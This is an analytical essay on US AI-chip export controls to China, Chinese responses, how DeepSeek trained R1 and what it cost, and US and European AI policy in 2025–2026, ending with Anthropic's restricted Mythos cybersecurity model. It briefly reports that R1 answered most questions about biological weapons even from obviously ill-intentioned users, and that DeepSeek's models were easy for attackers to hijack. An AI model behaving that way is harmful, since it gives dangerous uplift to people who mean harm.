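Multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with stops it from scoring higher just by using shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. The other test was whether a chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

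The same rules barred American equipment and staff from Chinese factories that made advanced processors (14 or 16 nanometres and below) or the denser kinds of memory. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan, which make chipmaking machines that American companies do not, adopted their own limits.

Nvidia needed only weeks to return to the Chinese market. It slowed the connection between chips and left the computing speed alone.

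| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Barred from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed at first, stopped in April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Barred at first, licensed case by case from January 2026 |

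For a year, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that scored more than three times the threshold. In October 2023 the Biden administration dropped the link test and applied the threshold of 4,800 to speed alone. It also restricted weaker chips with a lot of computing power per square millimetre, because buyers could otherwise wire many of them together. To make resale to China harder, it extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored just under a lower threshold of 2,400 for less dense chips. The H20 was slow at training models, but its fast memory made it good at running them.

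In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of the stacked, high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and blacklisted 140 more companies. A month later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. Allies and companies protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

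### From the H20 ban to the rule of November 2026

President Trump first tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Three months later it allowed the sales again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The formal rule followed in January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). It allowed case-by-case licences for chips with a performance score below 21,000, a limit that admits the H200 but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell line.

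Washington then approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted the imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim head, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why.

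The day before, the US government had made public a rule against a different route, in which Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rented them in foreign data centres. Megaspeed, for example, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

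The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million, which about 760 H200s reach. A developer needs far more than that to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The government exempted systems that recommend products or videos, and added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States. It also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion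 Rule.

As of early December 2026, Chinese companies cannot legally buy Blackwell chips. They can apply for H200s, but Nvidia has stopped shipping them. They can rent large amounts of advanced computing power abroad only from a licensed supplier.

A new Chinese advance probably did not prompt the November rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pressed for action on Megaspeed for months but that the Commerce Department had stood in the way. Commerce normally drafts such rules, but this time it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump to keep the controls loose. The rule came out four days after Huang resigned in a scandal that involved a former Megaspeed executive, though Nvidia reinstated him later that month. The worry about rented chips predated the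 scandal, but the scandal probably determined when the rule came out.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and Huawei

Chinese companies bought what they could before each new control took effect. In the summer of 2023, expecting a tighter rule, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, most for delivery in 2024. The October rule then blocked the later deliveries. China's chip factories also bought machinery early, spending nearly $50 billion on it in 2024, more than the factories of any other country. Huawei obtained processors from TSMC through an intermediary until TSMC found out in 2024. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei got more than two million.

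Smuggled chips are harder to count. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis now believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that would be about a million chips. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

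The state put more money into domestic chips. Its main investment fund for the industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47 billion) in 2024. If the third round had grown by the same percentage as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan. Two earlier rounds are weak evidence of a trend, and the 2019 round itself followed the American action against ZTE and Huawei. Still, these figures give no reason to think that the 2022 controls caused most of the spending.

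Huawei is the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, and estimates of its output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private analysts expected several times as many, partly because they counted the processors from TSMC. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 units of the 910C, then its best chip, in 2026. A 910C does about four-fifths as many operations a second as an H200.

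Beijing also pressed companies to stop buying from Nvidia. In July 2025, two weeks after the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a "back door". By September the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have made Beijing less willing to accept the chips. He had said on television that the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers just enough to get them "addicted" to American technology, and the *Financial Times* reported that some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting.

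In early November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Together they have about a quarter more computing power than all the 910C chips Huawei had planned for the year. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each and wanted more.

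### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers and weapons makers need. It produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as strong magnets. When China has restricted exports of these materials, it has usually done so within days of a Western measure.

| Western measure | Chinese measure |
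|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands publishes limits on chipmaking machines | 3 July 2023: export licences for gallium and germanium |
| 17 October 2023: the United States tightens its chip rules | 20 October 2023: export licences for more kinds of graphite |
| 2 December 2024: the United States restricts memory and blacklists 140 companies | 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
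| 2 April 2025: Trump announces worldwide tariffs | 4 April 2025: export licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025: the United States extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: licences for more rare earths, and for some foreign goods that contain them |

This is better evidence of a side effect than a speech or a budget, because five such pairs are unlikely to be a coincidence. But China had evidently prepared the measures in advance and was waiting for an occasion to use them, since no ministry drafts a ban in a day. It had also used export restrictions before, when it withheld rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010. The most damaging step, in April 2025, was a response to tariffs and had little to do with chips.

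That step worked. Some carmakers had to halt production for lack of magnets, and Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States had allowed H20 sales to China again as part of a trade deal that included magnets. After the broader October expansion, Trump first threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi, and each side suspended its latest measures for a year. In the deterrence model's terms, Chinese firmness made the United States more willing to bargain. But when the United States loosened its controls, China declined most of the chips and didn't make the further demands that the model predicts.

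Both suspensions of China's controls now run until January 2027. China extended the pause on the October 2025 rules to 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the pause on the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, although the part that forbids sales to American military users remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports. The November extension broke the pattern in the table, since it came eight days after Washington had made its rule on rented chips public. The two governments were negotiating a longer trade deal at the time, and China may have valued the deal more than a quick reply. (It has also proposed limits on exporting its own AI models.)

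### Did the controls backfire?

Critics of the controls think that they gave Chinese chip companies the customers that subsidies could not. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to choose domestic chips, because Nvidia's were faster and programmers already knew its software. Once Nvidia's best chips became scarce, Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon gained buyers, revenue and reports from engineers about what did not work. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times what it had been a year earlier. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) makes this argument to investors. Huang, who had the most to sell in China, made it to politicians and called it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's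 exit* (2026).

A related argument is that the shortage of chips led Chinese laboratories to use them more efficiently. The best example is DeepSeek's V3, the model from late 2024 on which the company built its better-known R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips whose links to one another Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rules. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips, which reduced the time lost to the slow links.

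Supporters of the controls reply that customers are of little use to Chinese chipmakers if they can't make enough chips. Chinese factories cannot buy the ASML machines that print the finest patterns, so they have to expose each layer several times with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who favours strict controls, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's that year and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster.

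The evidence favors supporters of the controls on whether Chinese laboratories are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Tencent said in 2025 that it was spending less than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. These statements are credible because Chinese executives gain nothing at home by admitting that American policy hurts them. Prices also suggest a shortage. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 a Chinese seller quoted roughly three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s. But Beijing caused some of that scarcity, with 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

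The evidence that chip controls made DeepSeek more efficient is weaker than it looks. Its work on slow links between chips was clearly a response to the rules, but most of its other savings came from methods any laboratory would want, such as using only part of a model for each word, which Google researchers had helped develop years earlier. American laboratories with plenty of chips have also cut their costs steeply. Efficient laboratories still benefit from having more chips, so greater efficiency does not cancel out the loss of hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, an advanced American chip, so the model does not show what a Chinese company can do without such chips.

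The critics have a stronger case about Beijing's preferences. Until 2025 the government mostly let its companies buy whatever Nvidia could legally sell them, and Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025. In 2026 the government refused chips that its own companies wanted and that Huawei could not replace. It accepted this significant loss for the sake of independence, after the H20 ban of April 2025 had shown how suddenly supply could stop. If the controls caused the change, the United States cannot fully undo their effect by lifting them.

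Supporters and critics of the controls are partly talking about different years. Controls can leave China with less computing power in 2026 but a stronger chip industry in 2035. Which effect matters more depends on how soon AI becomes decisive, if it ever does, and on whether China can buy chipmaking machines. Limits on chips create demand for Chinese chips, which Chinese factories can't meet if the machines are also restricted. The controls are therefore most likely to backfire if governments enforce the limits on chips but not those on machines. China's equipment purchases in 2024 suggest that this happened to some extent.

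### What China would have done without the controls

China would have tried to make its own chips even without the American controls. It set up its chip fund in 2014, and under the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 it hoped to supply most of its own chips within ten years. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, was already shipping 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022, before the American rules of that October. But earlier programmes had spent heavily without persuading Chinese companies to give up foreign suppliers. The United States did more to change their minds when it cut off ZTE and Huawei between 2018 and 2020, so a fair picture of China without American controls would have to exclude those measures as well as the 2022 rules.

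Without the controls, the clearest difference would have been that Chinese laboratories kept buying Nvidia's best chips. By Huang's account, Nvidia once had about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips. The laboratories would probably still have had less computing power than the Americans. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by ABC News, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, announced about $53 billion over three years. Chinese companies might have budgeted for more if more chips had been available, as Tencent's case suggests, but hardly eight or ten times more. The controls widened a gap in computing power that higher American spending had already created.

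China would probably have introduced its April 2025 rare-earth export licences even without the American chip controls, because it was responding to Trump's tariffs. Without the chip controls, it probably would not have restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite when it did.

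## DeepSeek's R1 model and American policy in 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as o1, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply. No earlier Chinese AI model had alarmed Western investors and politicians as much. Over the rest of the year the Trump administration cut back federal AI rules and tried to stop US states from making their own, and its officials often said this was necessary to beat China. But Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, and he had promised some of these changes more than a year earlier.

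### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. DeepSeek made it from its V3 model of December 2024, and its researchers describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They gave V3 problems whose answers a computer could check, such as competition mathematics, and had it write 16 answers to each one. A program rewarded the correct answers, and each answer then received a score that depended on how the whole group had done:

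score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it scores about 3.9. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a correct answer changes the model more when correct answers are rare.

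DeepSeek did not need human-written example solutions for this stage. During training, the model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its output mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek used thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 as an open-weight model under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell it, together with six smaller models trained on its answers. The company charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that R1 generated, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margins. Epoch AI thought that o1 was probably still slightly better and that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories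 in efficiency.

R1 reduced the American lead in models without ending it. It probably did more to increase China's influence over users, because developers everywhere could build on a strong Chinese model for free.

### What the reported cost left out

Many news reports put the cost of DeepSeek's model at about $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers only V3. Training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The total excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated in the report, earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later put the chip time used to turn V3 into R1 at another $294,000.

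Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost of the training run, but the figure is plausible. Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters work on any one token, and training takes about six operations for each of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

By Epoch AI's calculation, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do this in 55 days at about 23% of their top speed, which is unremarkable.

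DeepSeek's total spending was far higher than $6 million. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. Training V3 would have occupied about 4% of them. Patel and colleagues put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, and compared the $6 million figure to the price of one component mistaken for the price of the whole product.

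It is fairer to compare V3's training run with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Patel and colleagues say cost Anthropic tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's run was still much cheaper, but Patel and colleagues also cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that matched OpenAI's GPT-4o seven months after its release, as DeepSeek did with V3, would need a little under half the computing power just by keeping up with the field.

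### The market fall of 27 January

On Monday 27 January Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street's history. The Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and an index of chip companies 9.2%, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could build a good model so cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips, data centres and power stations than they had planned.

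DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier and R1 a week earlier. By that Monday, its free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store, so people who did not read technical reports had noticed it. Patel and colleagues point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model with roughly similar scores in December, and it attracted little attention. They think R1 got more attention partly because it came from China.

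It was also reasonable to expect cheaper AI to raise demand for chips, because people might use much more of it, just as Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Patel and colleagues saw early signs of this when prices rose for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases in spending within two weeks of the fall, and by June Nvidia's shares had passed their previous record. Investors were probably wrong to expect lower demand for chips, though they were right that American companies faced a serious competitor.

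On the day of the fall, Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but added that a cheaper way to build AI could also be good for the United States.

### What followed in the United States

American governments and companies took many steps on AI in 2025. R1 directly caused some of them and had nothing to do with others.

| Date in 2025 | Step | R1's role |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes President Biden's AI order | None. He had promised it since 2023. |
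| 23 January | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on American AI "dominance" | Probably none. It fits his earlier promises. |
| From 24 January | The Navy, several states and other bodies ban DeepSeek's app | Direct cause |
| 29 January and 6 February | Members of Congress introduce bills against Chinese AI and DeepSeek | Direct cause, though the first bill went well beyond DeepSeek |
| 11 February | Vice President J. D. Vance attacks heavy regulation in Paris | Little. His view was older. |
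| March | AI companies send proposals to the White House | An argument for requests they mostly had already |
| 22 May to 1 July | The House votes to block state AI laws, and the Senate refuses | Rivalry with China served as an argument |
| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Planned before the market fall, but R1 probably strengthened the part on open models |
| 5 August | OpenAI releases two open-weight models | Sped up |
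| 11 December | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Rivalry with China served as an argument |

### Orders that Trump had already promised

Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's AI order "on Day One", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Republican Party put the promise in its platform in July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The complaints were mostly domestic. The party said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and it promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

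Trump kept the promise within hours of taking office. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 other measures, without mentioning China. The AI order is listed between one on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank.

Three days later Trump signed the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, and told agencies to find and undo anything based on Biden's order that might hinder that goal. Fortune (2025) noted that Trump did not name any existing policy that was holding AI back. He did not name a foreign country either. Someone in the White House could conceivably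 have had R1 in mind on 23 January, but the market fall came four days later.

Americans had used the rivalry with China as an argument against regulation for years before R1. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline that ends in 2023, includes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 argument that privacy rights would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In September 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust laws would help China. Their ties to large technology companies became public a week later. By the summer of 2024, the Washington Examiner reported, critics of Biden's AI order were also warning that it endangered American dominance over China. A general fear of China may therefore have contributed to Trump's policy even though R1 did not. The effect of that fear is hard to measure because it has no starting date to compare with the dates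 of the decisions.

In his speech at the Paris AI summit, Vance also repeated his earlier opposition to heavy AI regulation. Fortune had reported in July 2024 that his views on AI reflected ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit its regulation. He told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and he warned European governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. DeepSeek probably made that warning more topical, but he mainly criticized European regulation.

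### Bans on the app

DeepSeek's app sends its users' data to servers in China, and most governments that banned it gave this as a reason. On 24 January, before the market fall, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app on 30 January. Texas banned it from state government devices on 31 January, and Australia banned it from federal government devices on 4 February. South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months. But India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, so some of the concern was about giving confidential documents to any foreign chatbot.

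The bans did little to stop people from using the model itself. Anyone with enough hardware could run R1 without sending data to China, and Microsoft began offering it to cloud customers on 29 January. A ban could end the access to data that China had gained from the app's success, but it could not take back the weights that people had already downloaded.

In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley proposed on 29 January to ban the import and export of AI technology between the United States and China. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a much narrower bill to keep DeepSeek off federal devices. Congress passed neither in 2025, but in the defence act of that December it told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. American legislators were thus willing to act against a particular Chinese product when the cost to American companies was small. (Proposals to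 restrict Chinese models more widely returned in 2026.)

OpenAI also took steps to protect its technology. In late January, it said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for training. Patel and colleagues predicted that companies would start checking who their customers were, and in April OpenAI announced identity checks for developers who wanted its most advanced models.

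### Company requests and the fight over state laws

In February the White House invited proposals for its action plan, which gave companies a chance to connect their requests to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many of their statements. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. It argued that the United States would lose the race if American companies could not train on copyrighted works, and complained that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The companies would have wanted fewer state laws and the right to use copyrighted material even without DeepSeek.

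Anthropic's submission shows that a rival's gain can also be a reason for more oversight. The company asked the government to remove barriers to building data centres and deploying AI, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model quickly. It reported that R1 had answered most of the company's questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's bad intentions were obvious.

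In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the idea, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without European-style rules. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Many Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers, and child-safety groups lobbied against the ban. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had already proposed a pause on new AI rules in 2024, before R1's release. Senators evidently did not see R1 as enough reason to accept the ban.

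Trump tried again in December with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he said he had ended Biden's "attempt to paralyze this industry". States continued to pass AI laws. California enacted one in September that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York approved a similar law in December.

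### The Action Plan and American open models

The administration published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, one day after the deadline Trump had set in January. The law firm Skadden describes the plan's focus as deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls (*White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). Trump would almost certainly have published a similar plan even if DeepSeek had not released R1.

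R1 probably influenced the plan's support for open-weight models. Officials wrote that such models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards, and they wanted those models to be American. The Biden administration had also declined to recommend restrictions on open models in 2024, but it had been less concerned with spreading American ones abroad. The plan also directed the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In September the department's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models were weaker than leading American ones and much easier for attackers to hijack. R1 was the main reason for this extra safety testing.

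OpenAI's release of open models is the best example of a step that R1 sped up. The company had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. OpenAI announced in March that it would release one, and did so in August. R1 does not explain American open models in general, because Meta had released its Llama models openly since 2023 for its own commercial reasons.

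These releases helped the United States compete for users, but they may have weakened its control. Once people have downloaded a model, the company that made it can't correct or withdraw their copies, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. If open models become dangerous, countries competing to supply the most popular one could do more harm than the revocation of Biden's order.

### Does rivalry weaken safety rules?

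Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that fear of losing to a rival leads states to give up safety rules and leaves all of them less secure. Abiri calls the underlying belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view a government should win first and deal with the dangers later, because every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than the risks that rules would have reduced. The reasoning amounts to a simple comparison. Dropping a rule makes a country safer only if

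months gained × security value of each month > added risk.

Abiri disputes each part of it, starting with the assumption that a lead can last. On a popular leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and its companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion for Chinese ones. But ideas spread through open models, published research, security breaches and employees who change jobs. If China catches up within months, an American government that drops a rule to get ahead will soon lose the advantage but still face the danger it accepted.

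The leaderboard figures are real but easy to overinterpret. A lead of 1.7% meant people preferred the American answer roughly 53% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time a year earlier. People comparing answers to everyday questions may not notice an advantage in difficult research or cyberattacks. Abiri also cites a general knowledge test on which the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3, but V3 scored 88.5%, and the best models had little room left to improve. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had caught up with o1 quickly because reasoning training was new and offered easy gains, and they expected later gaps to last longer. R1 is therefore weak evidence that every American lead will disappear in a few months.

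Abiri also disputes the assumption that safety rules slow companies down much. Some companies report that clear rules help them by reducing uncertainty, and research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness. AI may be different, since a required test could delay a release by weeks, and weeks matter in this field. But the federal rules that Trump removed were light. Biden's order mainly directed government agencies, though it also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Removing it therefore can't have sped American companies up much, and it probably did less direct harm than Abiri's argument might suggest.

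The last assumption is that being first makes a country safer overall. Abiri expects weaker oversight to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually lead states to deploy AGI that nobody can control. These dangers also threaten the country that wins the race.

Abiri's argument is in some tension with its title. "Mutually assured deregulation" sounds like a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which only an enforceable agreement can help. But Abiri mostly argues that leads are brief and rules are a small burden, so a state gains nothing by dropping its rules even when its rival does, and should keep them without a treaty. This is the more hopeful position, because it implies that Washington could correct its mistake without waiting for Beijing.

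China's behaviour fits the theory only partly. In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Chinese government dropped a proposed licensing requirement from its rules on generative AI and softened a demand that all content be accurate. It kept its censorship rules and security assessments, as Abiri acknowledges. After the American deregulation of early 2025, China kept its remaining rules, and in September 2025 it began to require labels on AI-generated content. China may have eased some rules because of American progress, but there was no sign of a spiral of deregulation.

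One of the two main replies to Abiri's argument is that American politicians already wanted lighter rules for domestic reasons and mentioned China because it was persuasive. The record of January 2025 strongly supports this for the revocation of Biden's order. Abiri partly agrees, since the article also blames technology companies that prefer to avoid accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories. Even if China was only an excuse, mentioning it may win over legislators who don't care about the domestic reasons, and it makes a rule harder to restore later.

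The other reply is that moving fast makes a country safer. The first country to have the strongest model can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software before an enemy does. It can also study dangerous abilities before its rivals have them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two to three years, but that halting American development would hand power to adversaries who did not share American values. A lead of a few months could also become decisive if AI greatly accelerates AI research, in which case the leaderboards of 2024 are a poor guide.

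This is a good argument for staying ahead but a weaker one for dropping safety rules. A government can speed up AI development by approving power stations faster or admitting more foreign researchers while keeping its testing requirements. Staying ahead and keeping safety rules conflict only when a particular rule causes a serious delay, and supporters of deregulation in 2025 rarely showed that one did. Early access also protects a country only if somebody uses the time to strengthen its defences.

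### Europe softens its rules

The European Union also retreated in 2025, though it had far more AI regulation to cut back. Its AI Act had become law in August 2024, with obligations taking effect in stages. On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech, the European Commission adopted a work programme that included plans to withdraw a proposed law making it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028.

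R1 probably had little to do with this. The former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had warned in a September 2024 report that complex regulation was holding European technology companies back, and he compared Europe mainly with the United States. The work programme can't have been a response to Vance's speech either, since officials had drafted it beforehand. Later American pressure may have had more influence, because Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

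European leaders worried about falling behind. At the Paris summit Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the AI race was far from over and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment. China signed the summit's declaration, but Britain and the United States declined to. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain had no comprehensive AI law to weaken, but the new name reflected a narrower focus on threats such as cyberattacks.

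Europe's concessions were selective. The rules for developers of general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most capable models, took effect on schedule in August 2025, although the companies' letter had asked to pause these rules too. Those duties fall mostly on American companies, whereas the delayed rules would have applied to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers. If fear of foreign competition was the main motive, governments would relax the rules that burden their own companies and keep those that mostly burden foreign ones, which is roughly what happened.

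## American models that others could not use: Mythos and the access order of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations. In June the US government barred every foreigner from Anthropic's two newest models, and for two weeks no customer anywhere could use either.

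Mythos was an American gain that others could not use, unlike DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese gain that anyone could download. Chinese officials feared that the United States would use Mythos against them and drew up limits on exporting China's own best models. American allies mostly asked for access. But before Mythos, China had already begun to guard its AI companies, and allied governments were already paying for AI of their own.

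### What Mythos could do, and who got it

Most large programs contain mistakes that could let an outsider steal data or take over a computer. Software makers look for these flaws to fix them, while criminals and intelligence agencies look for them to break in. Finding them used to require rare experts and a lot of time. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’* quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser".

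Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic worried Mythos would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first, and it called the scheme Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) names Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the first partners, and every organisation on its list is American.

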